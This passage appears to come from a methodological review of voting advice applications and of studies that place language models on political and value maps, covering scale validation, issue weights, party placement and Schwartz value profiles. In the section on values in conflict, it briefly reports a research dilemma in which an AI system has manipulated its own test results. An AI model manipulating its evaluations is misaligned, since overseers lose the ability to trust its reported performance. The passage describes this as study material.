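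The 42 per cent figure shows that the axes affect the result, but not that the new result is better. Germann and colleagues do have some evidence of improvement. On the new map, the positions of five parties looked more like those in an expert survey, and the positions of their supporters looked more like those in a post-election survey. With only five parties, they had to judge this by eye.

The method also places parties on axes derived from voters' answers, although parties may not combine issues the way voters do. Germann and colleagues defend this by arguing that a VAA is meant to serve voters. Germann and Mendez later applied the method to three more VAAs in *Dynamic Scale Validation Reloaded* (2016).

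Bruinsma (2020), in *A comparison of measures to validate scales in voting advice applications*, examined a larger set of maps, from 17 countries in EUVox, a VAA for the 2014 European election. EUVox had scales for economic issues, cultural issues and European integration. Most of the original scales had an H below 0.3. After the makers rebuilt them from early users' answers, H was typically around 0.4. Estonia's original scales had values between 0.13 and 0.20, and its rebuilt scales were still poor.

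Rebuilding a scale doesn't solve every problem. In Poland, it raised the H of the economic scale from 0.19 to 0.41, partly by dropping a statement about foreign loans that probably pointed in the wrong direction. But it hardly improved a second measure, which tests whether users treat the steps between the answer options as equal. The Polish scale went only from 0.49 to 0.44, where 0 is ideal and anything above 0.5 is bad. Bruinsma also notes that rebuilding a scale can give an early and a late user different advice for identical answers.

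Users can also misread a well-constructed map. In an online experiment for the thesis, Bruinsma asked people questions about several kinds of VAA graphics. Participants had trouble with some basic tasks and interpreted the same graphics in different ways. Germann and colleagues mention that a user might read a map directionally, looking for parties on the same side of the centre instead of the nearest one.

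### Placing a language model on a human map

When researchers place a language model on a political map, they usually want to compare it with people or parties. They can combine its answers on predefined axes, like those of Kieskompas and the Political Compass Test.

Another approach is to build the map from the answers of politicians, such as members of the Swiss parliament, and add the AI model afterwards. A statistical program finds the axes that best summarise the politicians' answers. It also estimates how strongly each statement is related to each axis, so that a politician's position predicts their answers as closely as possible. The researcher then projects the model onto the map by keeping these relationships fixed and finding the point whose predicted answers are closest to the model's actual ones. Leaving AI models out of the first step prevents a large batch of similar models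 from changing the axes.

A projection produces a point for any set of answers, even a random one. Suppose an axis runs from 0 (left) to 100 (right) and is based on five statements about taxes and five about immigration. The politicians on the map who want lower taxes also want less immigration. A model gives the most left-wing answer to every tax statement and the most right-wing answer to every immigration statement. Its best-fitting position is 50, the same as that of a politician who gives a moderate answer to everything. That position predicts all ten of the politician's answers well but is off by 50 points on every one of the model's, so it would be wrong to call the model a centrist.

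A study that shows such a point should therefore also report how well the point predicts the model's answers, and how that fit compares with a typical politician's. Guttman errors offer another check. Bruinsma's thesis counts them for each user to find inconsistent answer patterns, and a researcher could do the same for a model, using the order of item difficulty among humans.

H itself is harder to apply, because it depends on differences between respondents. If the respondents are many different models, H shows whether the differences between them follow the axis. If they are repeated runs of one model, H can be misleading. For example, a model might give the left-wing answer to each statement with a probability of 80 per cent, independently of its other answers. It leans left on every statement, but H is about 0 because a left-wing answer to one statement doesn't make a left-wing answer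 to another more likely.

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compares how answers to different questions correlate in models and in people. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 143 questions from the World Values Survey. Each model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, and each repetition of the conversation counted as a separate respondent.

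Libovický then calculated how strongly the answers to each pair of questions correlated, first across the people surveyed in a country and then across a model's conversations. The self-correlation distance measures how much two such sets of correlations differ. It ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between countries, with the highest value for the United States and Iran, and from 1.1 to 2.1 between models and people.

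A model's average answers can be close to a population's even when its answers to different questions correlate differently. When Mistral 7B reasoned before answering, its average answers were about as close to the American averages as those of another Western country. But its answers were much more strongly correlated with each other than the Americans' were, and its self-correlation distance from the Americans was 1.62. Llama 3's correlations were about as strong overall as the Americans', but they were between different questions, so its distance was still 1.29.

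Strong correlations can also make a model pass a test for scalability when it shouldn't. If all its answers move left or right together, each axis of a two-dimensional map will have a high H. But its answers then vary along only one dimension, so its position on the second axis adds no information.

The procedure may explain part of the difference from humans. A chance answer early in a conversation could have influenced many later ones and strengthened the correlations. Asking each question in a new conversation would remove this influence, but then no single conversation would contain a complete questionnaire to treat as a respondent. The four models are also small and old by the standards of 2026, so larger ones may behave differently.

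The study also found that models looked less like humans with greedy decoding (a temperature of zero) than with random sampling. With answers scaled from 0 to 1, the mean squared difference between Mistral 7B with reasoning and the American averages was 0.188 with greedy decoding and 0.022 with sampling. The largest difference between any two countries was 0.069. Changing only the decoding method could therefore make this model seem either close to Americans or further from them than any population in the study.

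With sampling, the mean squared difference settled after about 100 conversations, while most earlier studies had used between one and ten. Each conversation can be plotted as a separate point on a map. The more tightly the points cluster, the more consistent the model's position is and the better its average position describes individual conversations.

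## Weighting the issues

A voter may care a lot about rents and hardly at all about air traffic, but without issue weights both have the same influence on the match. StemWijzer and the Wahl-O-Mat only let users double a statement's weight. Euandi and smartvote also let them halve it, and the Austrian application Wahlkabine has a scale from 0 to 9. Vote Compass offers no weights, according to an overview by Berdoz and colleagues.

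### What a weight does to the ranking

In the city-block formula, the weight w multiplies the difference between the user's answer u and the party's answer p:

∑ w|u − p|

In the made-up example with five statements, party A disagrees strongly with the user on the fifth statement, and party C gives the same answer as the user. The table shows the distances for different weights on that statement. The other four keep a weight of 1, and the shortest distance is in bold.

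| Weight of statement 5 | Party A | Party B | Party C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (skipped) | **0** | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | **2** | **2** | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | **3** | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | **4** |

The user's opinions are the same in every row, but doubling the weight of the fifth statement changes the best match from B to C, and skipping the statement changes the best match to A.

Smartvote's former Euclidean formula, √∑(w(u − p))², squared the weight along with the difference. Doubling a statement's weight therefore multiplied its contribution to the sum by four, and halving the weight divided that contribution by four. For the same difference in answers, a doubled statement counted 16 times as much as a halved one, whereas it counts four times as much under the city-block rule.

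Smartvote published its weights on an information page but did not show them next to the questions. Berdoz and colleagues tested other weights on the 2023 data, using only voters who had weighted at least one question. Parties on the left and right appeared more often among the top recommendations when the weights were 10 and 1/10, while centre parties appeared more often when the weights were close to 1. A moderate candidate is rarely far from a voter on any question, which helps when all the questions count about equally. If a few count much more than the rest, a candidate from one side may match the voter better on those. The effect was modest, since the best choice of weights raised a party's visibility by about 15 per cent, while changing the matching rule could raise it by up to 105 per cent.

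A questionnaire without weights still gives some issues more influence than others. If it has six statements about immigration and one about housing, immigration has six times as many chances to affect the match. Berdoz and colleagues point out that adding the negation of a question effectively doubles the weight of the original. They found groups of smartvote questions whose answers correlated at about 0.8, so the match counted overlapping opinions more than once and gave their topics extra weight.

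### Weights from party manifestos

Weights can also come from the parties. Walgrave and colleagues repeated their simulation of 500,000 random questionnaires with weights taken from the Flemish parties' manifestos. They coded the manifestos by topic and gave statements on an issue more weight in a party's score if the party had devoted more of its manifesto to that issue. For example, agreeing with a party about welfare raised its score more if it had written a lot about welfare.

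| Party or alliance | Average share of advice, weighted (%) | Standard deviation, unweighted | Standard deviation, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian democrats | 12.9 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Far right | 11.1 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Liberals | 7.0 | 3.9 | 8.4 |
| Socialists | 35.6 | 7.2 | 8.2 |
| Greens | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Average | 14.0 | 4.3 | 5.5 |

The average standard deviation rose from 4.3 to 5.5 percentage points, and Walgrave and colleagues conclude that the choice of statements matters even more when statements have weights. But the liberals account for about three quarters of the rise. Without them, the average rose only from about 4.4 to 4.8. The greens' share of the advice varied less than before.

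The liberals' results can't be normally distributed, although Walgrave and colleagues describe the weighted results that way. A normal distribution with the liberals' average of 7.0 and standard deviation of 8.4 would put about a fifth of the results below zero, which is impossible for a share of advice. Many questionnaires probably gave the liberals almost no recommendations, while some gave them a great many.

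Uneven weights should generally make a result somewhat more exposed to chance, because it then depends mostly on fewer statements. Survey statisticians measure this with the effective number of items, (∑w)² ÷ ∑w². If a user doubles the weight of 5 of 30 statements, the result is about as exposed to chance as one from 27 equally weighted statements. If those five count ten times as much as the rest, the effective number falls to about 11.

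The simulation doesn't show what effect users' own weights would have. A user who doubles the weight of a statement about pensions doubles it for every party, whereas the manifesto weights differed from party to party.

### Do users' own weights improve the match?

There is little evidence that users' weights produce better advice, even though users should know best what matters to them. One difficulty is deciding what counts as better. According to Walgrave and colleagues, Kleinnijenhuis and Krouwel assessed the added value of weights by judging how closely each method's advice resembled the parties' election results. A method could do well on that test while recommending the wrong party to most users, as long as the errors cancelled out.

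Berdoz and colleagues compare matching rules by how often the top-ranked list belongs to the party a voter prefers. This was true for 41.8 per cent of voters under city-block distance and 41.0 per cent under Euclidean distance. The comparison does not show how the same rule performs with and without weights.

They also measured how often voters disagreed with their recommended candidates on the questions those voters had weighted more heavily. The rate was 7.8 per cent with Euclidean distance and 11.0 per cent with city-block distance, which fits the larger effect of weights in the old Euclidean formula. However, a heavier weight almost automatically reduces such disagreement. The measure shows whether an application follows the user's priorities, but lower disagreement may not benefit a user who marked a statement in passing, without knowing what the mark would do.

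Berdoz and colleagues suggest replacing smartvote's numerical weights with a choice between skipping a question, counting it normally and treating it as a deal-breaker. A deal-breaker would exclude every candidate whose answer differed from the user's. Users would find that easier to understand than a weight of 2, although a few deal-breakers could leave them with no candidates.

### What importance could mean for a model

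A voter who doubles the weight of the statement on pensions may be about to retire, or may have parents who depend on a pension. The policy will affect her, and by giving pensions more weight she accepts a worse match on another issue.

A language model can also rate the importance of pensions from 1 to 5 when prompted. But it has no pension, and it gives up nothing by choosing a high rating. It could rate all 38 statements of a Wahl-O-Mat as very important, and the weights would then cancel out. Its ratings may also just reflect how often people call a subject important in its training text.

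Researchers have therefore made the model choose between two values or outcomes, and inferred a ranking from many such choices. The model itself still loses nothing, but it can no longer rate everything highly.

### From choices to a scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. Each prompt gave the model two descriptions and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each comparison with the order reversed, so a model that always picked A would be scored as indifferent between the two.

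They then assigned each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model favours it. In the Thurstonian model they used, the utility of an outcome varies randomly around an average μ with a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets.

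Suppose that cheaper rents have an average utility of 1.0, faster trains 0.4 and lower air fares –0.2, each with a variance of 0.5. The square root of the summed variances is then 1 for any pair. Rents and trains differ by 0.6, as do trains and air fares, so the model should choose rents over trains, and trains over air fares, in 73 per cent of comparisons. Rents and air fares differ by 1.2, so it should choose rents in 88 per cent. A researcher can leave this last pair out when estimating the utilities and then check the prediction against the model's choices. If the model usually chose air fares over rents, its preferences would form a circle and no set of utilities would fit them.

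Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models and found that such circles were rarer in larger models. In the largest, they occurred in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that large models have coherent value systems.

However, coherent choices don't show how much an outcome matters. Someone who always takes 11 euros over 10 and always takes 1,000 euros over 10 is equally consistent in both choices, although the second matters far more. The formula measures a difference in utility relative to the randomness of the choices, so a slight preference looks large if the model expresses it every time. Using this number as an issue weight would mistake the consistency of a preference for its strength.

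The format may even create the preference. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) re-examined this work's finding that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no middle option, and it again favoured some countries. When they added the option "No preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

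Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of fitting utilities, so they did not exactly repeat the original calculation. The neutral answers also don't prove that the model would treat the countries equally if it had to divide a limited aid budget. But without a neutral option, a researcher can't tell whether the model prioritizes one country or had to choose between countries it rates equally.

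### Values in conflict

Abstract questions and concrete dilemmas can produce quite different rankings of a model's values. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used both to rank 16 values, such as privacy, truthfulness and care. For the stated ranking, they put 1,200 questions to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about which of two values was more important. For the other ranking, their LitmusValues method used 3,000 dilemmas. In one, an AI system has manipulated its test results, but exposing it would halt clinical trials that are helping terminally ill patients.

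Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the dilemmas and labelled the values behind each action. Every choice counted as a win for the values on the chosen side, and these wins were used to give each value an Elo rating, as in chess. Both tested models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly, but it came first in the ratings based on their choices.

The correlation between the two rankings was –0.115 for GPT-4o and –0.318 for Claude. With only 16 values, a correlation weaker than about 0.5 in either direction could plausibly be due to chance. The rankings therefore look unrelated, and there isn't enough evidence to call them opposed.

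Chiu and colleagues treat the choices in the dilemmas as revealed preferences. These were more consistent across subject areas than the stated preferences were across wordings. But the choices are still only answers about what the model would do in a story. The reason for each choice is also uncertain, because one action can serve several values. Human annotators agreed that the labelled values supported the actions, but this doesn't establish that any of those values determined the choice.

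A single weight per value may also be too crude. Across ten models, privacy ranked 5.9 places higher on average when it concerned a human than when it concerned another AI system. For justice, the gap was 6.9 places.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, looked more closely at how priorities shift with the situation. They derived 12 pairs of conflicting values, such as power and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle with conflicting ones on opposite sides. They wrote 36 scenarios about these pairs and varied the instructions, which gave 1,440 questions. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.7-Max, answered them and completed a standard 40-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values.

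GPT-4o rated how well the responses fitted each value on a scale from 1 to 6, and the researchers compared each value's rating with the model's average. Benevolence, or concern for people close to oneself, averaged 0.64 points higher in the conflicts than in the questionnaire, and tradition averaged 0.78 points higher. Both rose in all ten models. Universalism fell by 0.53 points and conformity by 0.99. When the prompt demanded an immediate, binding choice, security rose in all ten models and tradition lost most of its gain.

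The order was also easy to change. Zhang and colleagues told the models to argue as someone who favoured a value or as someone who opposed it. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the response expressed the value most strongly under the favourable role, less under a neutral prompt and least under the opposing role. Scores under the two roles differed by 2.46 points on average. When an instruction made one value the supreme principle, that value came first in all 20 cases tested, even if it had previously been last.

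This flexibility had limits. All ten models spoke neutrally or favourably of universalism and self-direction even when a prompt invited criticism, though they readily criticised achievement and tradition. Some of a model's evaluations of values may therefore be more stable than the priorities it expresses in a particular role.

The choices alone do not produce a complete ranking of the ten values. Power and achievement compete only with universalism and benevolence, while security, conformity and tradition compete only with self-direction, stimulation and hedonism. Security is never compared with universalism, so even more choices of this kind could not show which of the two a model puts first. Zhang and colleagues can still rank all ten because they rely on GPT-4o's ratings, which agreed with human ratings about as well as the human raters agreed with each other. The questionnaire and the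 scenarios also differ in format, which may explain part of the shift between them that would otherwise be attributed to the conflict between values.

### Offering the model something it prefers

Researchers can also test whether an outcome that a model ranks highly works as an incentive. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first estimated utilities for seven models from choices between outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting particular policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the estimation, so the preferences were coherent in the sense of Mazeika and colleagues.

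The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated texts from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. Each task came in two versions, one with an outcome the model ranked high and one with an outcome it ranked low. A panel of other models compared the work without seeing the promised outcomes.

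Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, because responses to an explicit appeal to make an effort won 76.8 per cent of comparisons with responses to the ordinary prompt. The promised outcome did affect the models' work in some cases, making it worse when the sponsor would fund something harmful.

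The model did not do better work for what it ranked highly, which removes one reason for treating a model's utilities as measures of importance in the human sense. A preference can still guide a decision without making anyone work harder. A translator with firm political views, for example, may deliver the same quality to every client.

### Gemini as a voting adviser

A model that advises voters raises a different problem, because it may not apply the voter's priorities as given. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, by Atkinson and Saproza, tested this with 6,022 people who voted in the 2025 German election and took part in a survey afterwards. They had stated their positions on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate protection versus economic growth, each on a scale from 1 to 11, and rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5.

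Gemini 3 Flash received these answers for 20 people at a time and had to name the party each should vote for. Atkinson and Saproza compared its advice with the party closest to each voter by city-block distance, weighted by the importance ratings. They took the parties' positions from a survey of experts. The two recommendations agreed for just under 70 per cent of the voters. The party Gemini recommended was closer to the voter's own positions on these issues than the party they had actually voted for in just over half of cases, and further away in about 12 per cent.

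Gemini's errors favoured some parties. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29 per cent of the voters, compared with 19 to 20 per cent for the expert model, and the left-wing party Die Linke to 2 per cent, compared with the expert model's 5 per cent. Most of the additional AfD recommendations went to people whom the expert model had matched with the Christian democrats or the liberal FDP. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure, Gemini named the same party for 85 per cent of the voters, and the parties' overall shares hardly changed. Random variation therefore affects individual advice but can't explain the tilt towards the AfD.

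One explanation is that Gemini used its own issue weights, for example by giving immigration more importance than the voter did. Atkinson and Saproza list this possibility among several. Gemini may also assign the parties different positions, or may have learned more about the AfD because more of its training text was about that party. It may also match voters to parties by direction instead of distance.

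A made-up voter shows why the recommendations alone can't settle this. She answers 7 on taxes, 10 on immigration and 8 on climate, and gives each issue an importance of 3. Party P's positions are 7, 8 and 8, and party Q's are 8, 10 and 10. The weighted distance is 6 for P and 9 for Q, so P is the better match. Any of the following changes would put Q first:

| What the adviser does differently | Party P | Party Q | Better match |
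|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the weight of immigration | distance 12 | distance 9 | Q |
| Places P at 6 on immigration instead of 8 | distance 12 | distance 9 | Q |
| Uses the directional rule, with 6 as the midpoint | score 39 | score 78 | Q |

The expert model also assumes, debatably, that an issue rated 5 counts exactly five times as much as one rated 1. Gemini may have given "very important" issues even more weight. Judging by the smartvote data, stronger weights could help a party like the AfD and hurt centrist parties. But they should also have helped Die Linke, which Gemini recommended less often than the expert model did, so stronger weights can't easily explain the whole pattern.

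Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time. If they put the experts' party positions into the prompt and the surplus of AfD recommendations disappeared, the likely cause would be the party positions Gemini otherwise relies on. To test for hidden weights, they could keep a voter's opinions fixed, vary only how important immigration is to the voter, and see when the recommendation changed. Replacing the party names with letters would show whether the names mattered. Asking Gemini how it weighted the issues would be less informative, since its answer may not match how it produced the recommendation.

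Gemini may also have no fixed weights for the issues. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examined models that judged the value of different items to a person based on a description of that person's preferences. Even the average judgments did not fit a single stable set of dollar values. If voting advice works the same way, weights estimated from one set of questions may not predict the advice a voter gets when the questions change.

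## What the answers are compared with

A match depends on the reference positions as much as on the respondent's answers. If a VAA records by mistake that a party opposes a wealth tax, every user who answers that statement gets a wrong score for the party. The same mistake would distort a language model's match.

### Placing the parties

VAA makers can ask the parties, rely on experts, or work out the positions from election manifestos.

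Asking the parties for their answers, as StemWijzer and the Wahl-O-Mat do, avoids arguments over their programmes, but many parties don't reply. *Three sides of the same coin?* (Ferreira da Silva, Reiljan and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 40 per cent of parties cooperated with a European VAA in 2009, when it ran as the EU Profiler, and 54 per cent in 2019, when it ran as euandi. Parties that do reply may also choose the answers that will win them the most matches.

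Experts can place a party that never replies. In an expert survey, political scientists rate each party on general scales, such as economic left to right, and the organisers average the ratings. The best known in Europe, the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, now covers 25 years (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025, *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on Political Party Positioning in Europe*). Experts can consider what a party does in office as well as what it writes. However, they know less about small and new parties, and their own politics may influence their ratings. A rating on a general scale doesn't show a party's position on a specific policy, such as a tax on air traffic, so VAA teams have experts read party documents and choose the party's answer to each statement.

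Two people can read the same document differently. In a University of Twente exercise, 80 students placed German or Dutch parties on 16 EU Profiler statements, using the parties' 2009 manifestos. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement between coders, was too low on all 16 statements to support even tentative conclusions. A measure designed for rating scales gave better results for some statements. Students agreed more about Turkey joining the EU than about giving the European Parliament "more powers", which could mean many things. Trained experts would probably agree more. VAA teams also discuss difficult cases until they agree, but they may agree only because junior members give way to senior ones.

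Gemenis (2015), in *An iterative expert survey approach for estimating parties’ policy positions*, uses the Delphi method, a technique for questioning a panel in several rounds. The coders place the parties separately, see each other's answers without names, and can then revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a prominent member to dominate, though the panel can still converge on a mistake. Gemenis tried the method for a VAA in Germany. Placing many parties on many issues takes a lot of work. *Helping Citizens to Locate Political Parties in the Policy Space*, by Gemenis, Mendez and Wheatley, presents a dataset for the 2014 European election with 231 parties and 30 issues, or almost 7,000 positions.

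Researchers who code manifestos divide the text into short units and assign each to a category. A party's position on European integration, for example, is the percentage of favourable units minus the percentage of unfavourable ones. Suppose one party devotes 6 per cent of its manifesto to praising the EU and 1 per cent to criticising it, while another devotes 2 per cent to praise and nothing to criticism. The first party scores 5 and the second scores 2, although only the first criticises the EU. The score depends on how much a party writes about the subject as well as on its position. Manifestos are public, so anyone can check the coding, and the Manifesto Project's data go back to 1945. But parties tend to leave out awkward subjects, and a manifesto may not mention the policy in a VAA statement.

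Kieskompas introduced a combined method in 2006, which euandi also uses. The parties place themselves and cite evidence, while a team of experts places them separately. If the placements differ, the team asks the party for more evidence. If they still can't agree, the experts decide. Users can look up the quotations behind each position.

### How far the methods agree

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues compared party positions from the 2009, 2014 and 2019 editions of the European VAA with those from the Chapel Hill survey and the Manifesto Project. They used only statements that appeared in all three editions and combined them into three dimensions. The table shows the correlations.

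| Dimension | VAA and experts | VAA and manifestos | Experts and manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic left–right | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Cultural liberal–conservative | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| European integration | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

The VAA agrees most closely with the expert survey, perhaps partly because its placements also rely on experts. Even a correlation of 0.75 means that one source accounts for only 56 per cent of the variation in the other. If the VAA placed every party one step further left than the experts did, the correlation would also stay the same, but the parties' distances from a voter would change. And since each dimension combines several statements, these figures can't show whether a party's answer to any one statement is correct.

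Ferreira da Silva and colleagues found that the VAA and the expert survey differed less in where they placed parties that had helped to place themselves. They take this as support for involving the parties, although their statistical model explained little of the variation.

*Measuring Issue Congruence in Western Europe* (Gatti, 2026) did not find this effect. It compared the sources' estimates of the gap between a party's position and the average position of its voters, for 60 parties in 12 countries in 2014. Across five issues, the euandi estimates correlated at 0.53 with those based on the expert survey and at only 0.26 with those based on manifestos. On redistribution, the correlation between euandi and the manifestos was –0.09. Errors in measuring voters' positions also lower these correlations. The expert and manifesto estimates correlated at 0.47, but both used the same voter survey,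 which tends to raise their correlation.

Researchers therefore can't treat the sources as interchangeable. The party closest to a model may depend on whether researchers use the parties' own answers or their manifestos.

Chatbots that read manifestos for voters face the same difficulty. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* compared the positions Wahl.Chat attributed to five parties with the parties' own answers to the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements of 2025. The two differed in 25 per cent of cases, ranging from 21 per cent for the far-right AfD to 32 per cent for the Greens. Most of the differences were between a neutral position and a definite one, and only 5.5 per cent of all cases were direct contradictions. Another chatbot, Wahlweise, differed from the parties in more than half of cases.

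In one of the contradictions, the liberal FDP had agreed that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels. Wahl.Chat inferred from the party's support for climate-friendly technology that the FDP would probably disagree. A human coder with the same passages might have made the same mistake, so the 25 per cent reflects gaps in the manifestos as well as chatbot errors.

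### The court case over eight parties

Recording a party's positions accurately doesn't help the party if users don't see it in the comparison. The Wahl-O-Mat for the 2019 European election let users compare themselves with at most eight parties at a time, although about 40 were standing. Volt, a small pan-European party, went to court, and on 20 May, six days before the election, the administrative court in Cologne ordered bpb to stop offering the tool in that form. The court held that the limit put lesser-known parties at a disadvantage and violated their right to equal opportunity. Users could repeat the comparison with other parties, but someone who had never heard of Volt had little reason to select it. bpb took the Wahl-O-Mat offline and brought it back three days later, after a settlement with Volt. Later editions let users compare themselves with all the parties at once.

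Researchers also select parties when they compare a language model with only the largest ones. If the party whose answers best match the model's is a small one they left out, they will report another party as the closest.

The number of parties also affects how good the best match looks. Suppose a respondent answers 38 statements by tossing a coin, and the parties' answers are unrelated to each other. The average match with any one party is 50 per cent, but the best match will average about 61 per cent among seven parties and about 67 per cent among 30. Real parties resemble each other, which makes the effect smaller. Still, a best match of 65 per cent is weaker evidence of a political leaning when there are 30 parties than when there are seven.

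### What a 79 per cent match means

*A Cautionary Tale* also measured the political leaning of GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and a smaller version of DeepSeek R1. The researchers put the 38 statements from 2025 to each model five times. They then used the Wahl-O-Mat's formula, including its double weights, to compare the answers with those of the seven largest parties.

Averaged over the three models, the match was 79 per cent with the Greens, 77 per cent with the Social Democrats (SPD) and 76 per cent with the Left Party. It was 63 per cent with the newly founded BSW, 47 per cent with the Christian Democrats, 45 per cent with the FDP and 28 per cent with the AfD.

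Under the Wahl-O-Mat's rule, someone who answers by tossing a coin will on average match every party at 50 per cent. The 47 per cent match with the Christian democrats is therefore about what chance would produce, while the 28 per cent match with the AfD indicates regular disagreement. If all 38 statements count equally, about 95 per cent of people answering by coin toss would score between 34 and 66 per cent with a given party. The results for the Greens, the SPD, the Left Party and the AfD are outside this range, and the other three are inside it.

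A tendency to agree can also raise the match. If a party agrees with 26 statements, is neutral on 2 and rejects 10, a respondent who agrees with everything gets a match of 71 per cent, not far below 79. Researchers can easily calculate this always-agree score for each party and print it next to the model's match.

All three models matched much better with the Left Party, the Greens and the SPD than with the AfD, but the results don't show which party is closest. GPT-4o matched best with the Left Party, at 80.7 per cent, followed by the Greens at 79.6. That difference is smaller than a single Wahl-O-Mat point, which is worth 1.3 percentage points when all statements count equally, and GPT-4o's match with the Left Party had a standard deviation of 11.8 percentage points across the five runs. DeepSeek V3 was closest to the SPD, and the version of R1 tested was closest to the Greens.

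The prompts limit what this pattern shows about the models' ordinary behaviour. DeepSeek V3 at first replied that it was neutral because an AI can't give personal opinions, so the researchers told it to assume the role of a voter. They also sometimes had to ask ChatGPT to behave like a human. The published 86.3 per cent match with the SPD therefore describes the answers DeepSeek gave in the role of a voter.

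A gap of 51 points between the Greens and the AfD is too large to come from random answers. A habit of agreeing probably doesn't explain all of it either, because earlier evidence from ProbVAA shows that models also sided with left-wing parties on the statements they rejected. The most plausible explanation is a real leaning in the answers. But the total doesn't show which issues produced that leaning. Two models can both match the Greens at 79 per cent, one because of its answers on climate and the other because of its answers on welfare.

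### A public, a parliament or the developer's rules

A model's answer in favor of a higher minimum wage matches the Greens' position, but it may also match the view of most voters. Researchers can check this by putting the same statements to a representative sample of the public.

Researchers then have to decide whether to compare the model with the majority or with individual people. Suppose that 60 per cent of the public supports each of 30 proposals, and a model supports all 30. It agrees with the majority on every proposal, but with the average person on only 18. If each person's opinions on different proposals were unrelated, only about one person in 4.5 million would support all 30, as the model does. Researchers must also choose which country's public to use, and that choice is hard to justify for a chatbot with users all over the world.

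A parliament's votes have the advantage of being real decisions. But members often vote with their party or against the government regardless of what they think of the proposal. So a model that reads only the text of a motion may disagree with an opposition party that would have supported the same text from another sponsor.

Researchers can also compare a model's answers with the rules its developer publishes, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. This tests whether the model behaves as its developer intended. If the rules call for balance on contested political questions, a reply that presents both sides is a success, whereas a comparison with party positions has to score it as neutral or missing. However, a model can follow the rules perfectly even if they are biased.

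### Comparing a model with a theory of values

Party positions go out of date with each election, whereas a theory of values offers categories meant to apply to people anywhere. The most common choice for language models is Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Neighbouring values tend to go together, so people who care a lot about tradition usually also care about conformity, and care less about stimulation.

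A standard questionnaire for the theory, the 40-item PVQ, describes a person in each item and asks how similar the respondent is to them. Some respondents choose high ratings for almost everything, so researchers subtract each respondent's mean rating from their scores. Suppose one model averages 6 on universalism, 5 on security and 4 on power, with a mean of 5 over the whole questionnaire, and another averages 4, 3 and 2, with a mean of 3. After the subtraction, both score +1, 0 and –1, so they have the same priorities.

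This correction matters more for models than for people. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of 56 models in which response habits accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation in answers, compared with 9 to 16 per cent in humans. Subtracting the mean removes a general preference for high ratings, but the resulting scores show only priorities. If a model's score for security rises, its scores for other values must fall, even if its original ratings for them stayed the same.

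Researchers who write new items also need evidence that an answer expresses the value they assign to it. Value Portrait, a set of 104 situations with five possible responses each, asked people how closely each response resembled their own thinking and related these ratings to their scores on established questionnaires. If people who value security highly tend to identify with a response, that response counts towards security. This is better than relying on the researchers' intuition, but the link was found in humans, and a model may prefer the same response for its polite or cautious wording.

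### One model, several profiles

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's Schwartz profile stays the same when the question is asked in different ways. It used 5,144 situations from Value Portrait and three other collections to test 35 configurations of models with downloadable weights. Each model rated the possible responses separately, chose between pairs of them in both orders, and wrote its own answer.

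Only 17 configurations gave enough usable answers to compare ratings with choices. In the median configuration, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 73 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. This tendency passed all the researchers' checks in 10 of the 17 configurations.

The order of the ten values in a model's ratings had a median correlation of 0.73 with the order in its choices, but only 0.43 with the order in its written answers. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but when it had to choose between pairs, another response won all eight comparisons. The answer it wrote itself was mainly about legal options and safety.

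Some of this inconsistency may come from the programs that identify values in text. The main program found no value in almost half of the written answers, and its choice of leading value matched another program's only 31 per cent of the time. Even so, Chetvergov and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't support a single value profile for each model. Comparing a model's questionnaire profile with a human one may therefore reveal little about the values in the model's writing.

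### 106 models and 95,000 people

STONIC compares a model mainly with itself. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. They took 242 questions from the survey and marked which of Schwartz's ten values each answer supports or opposes. This gave every person and model a position in a ten-dimensional space.

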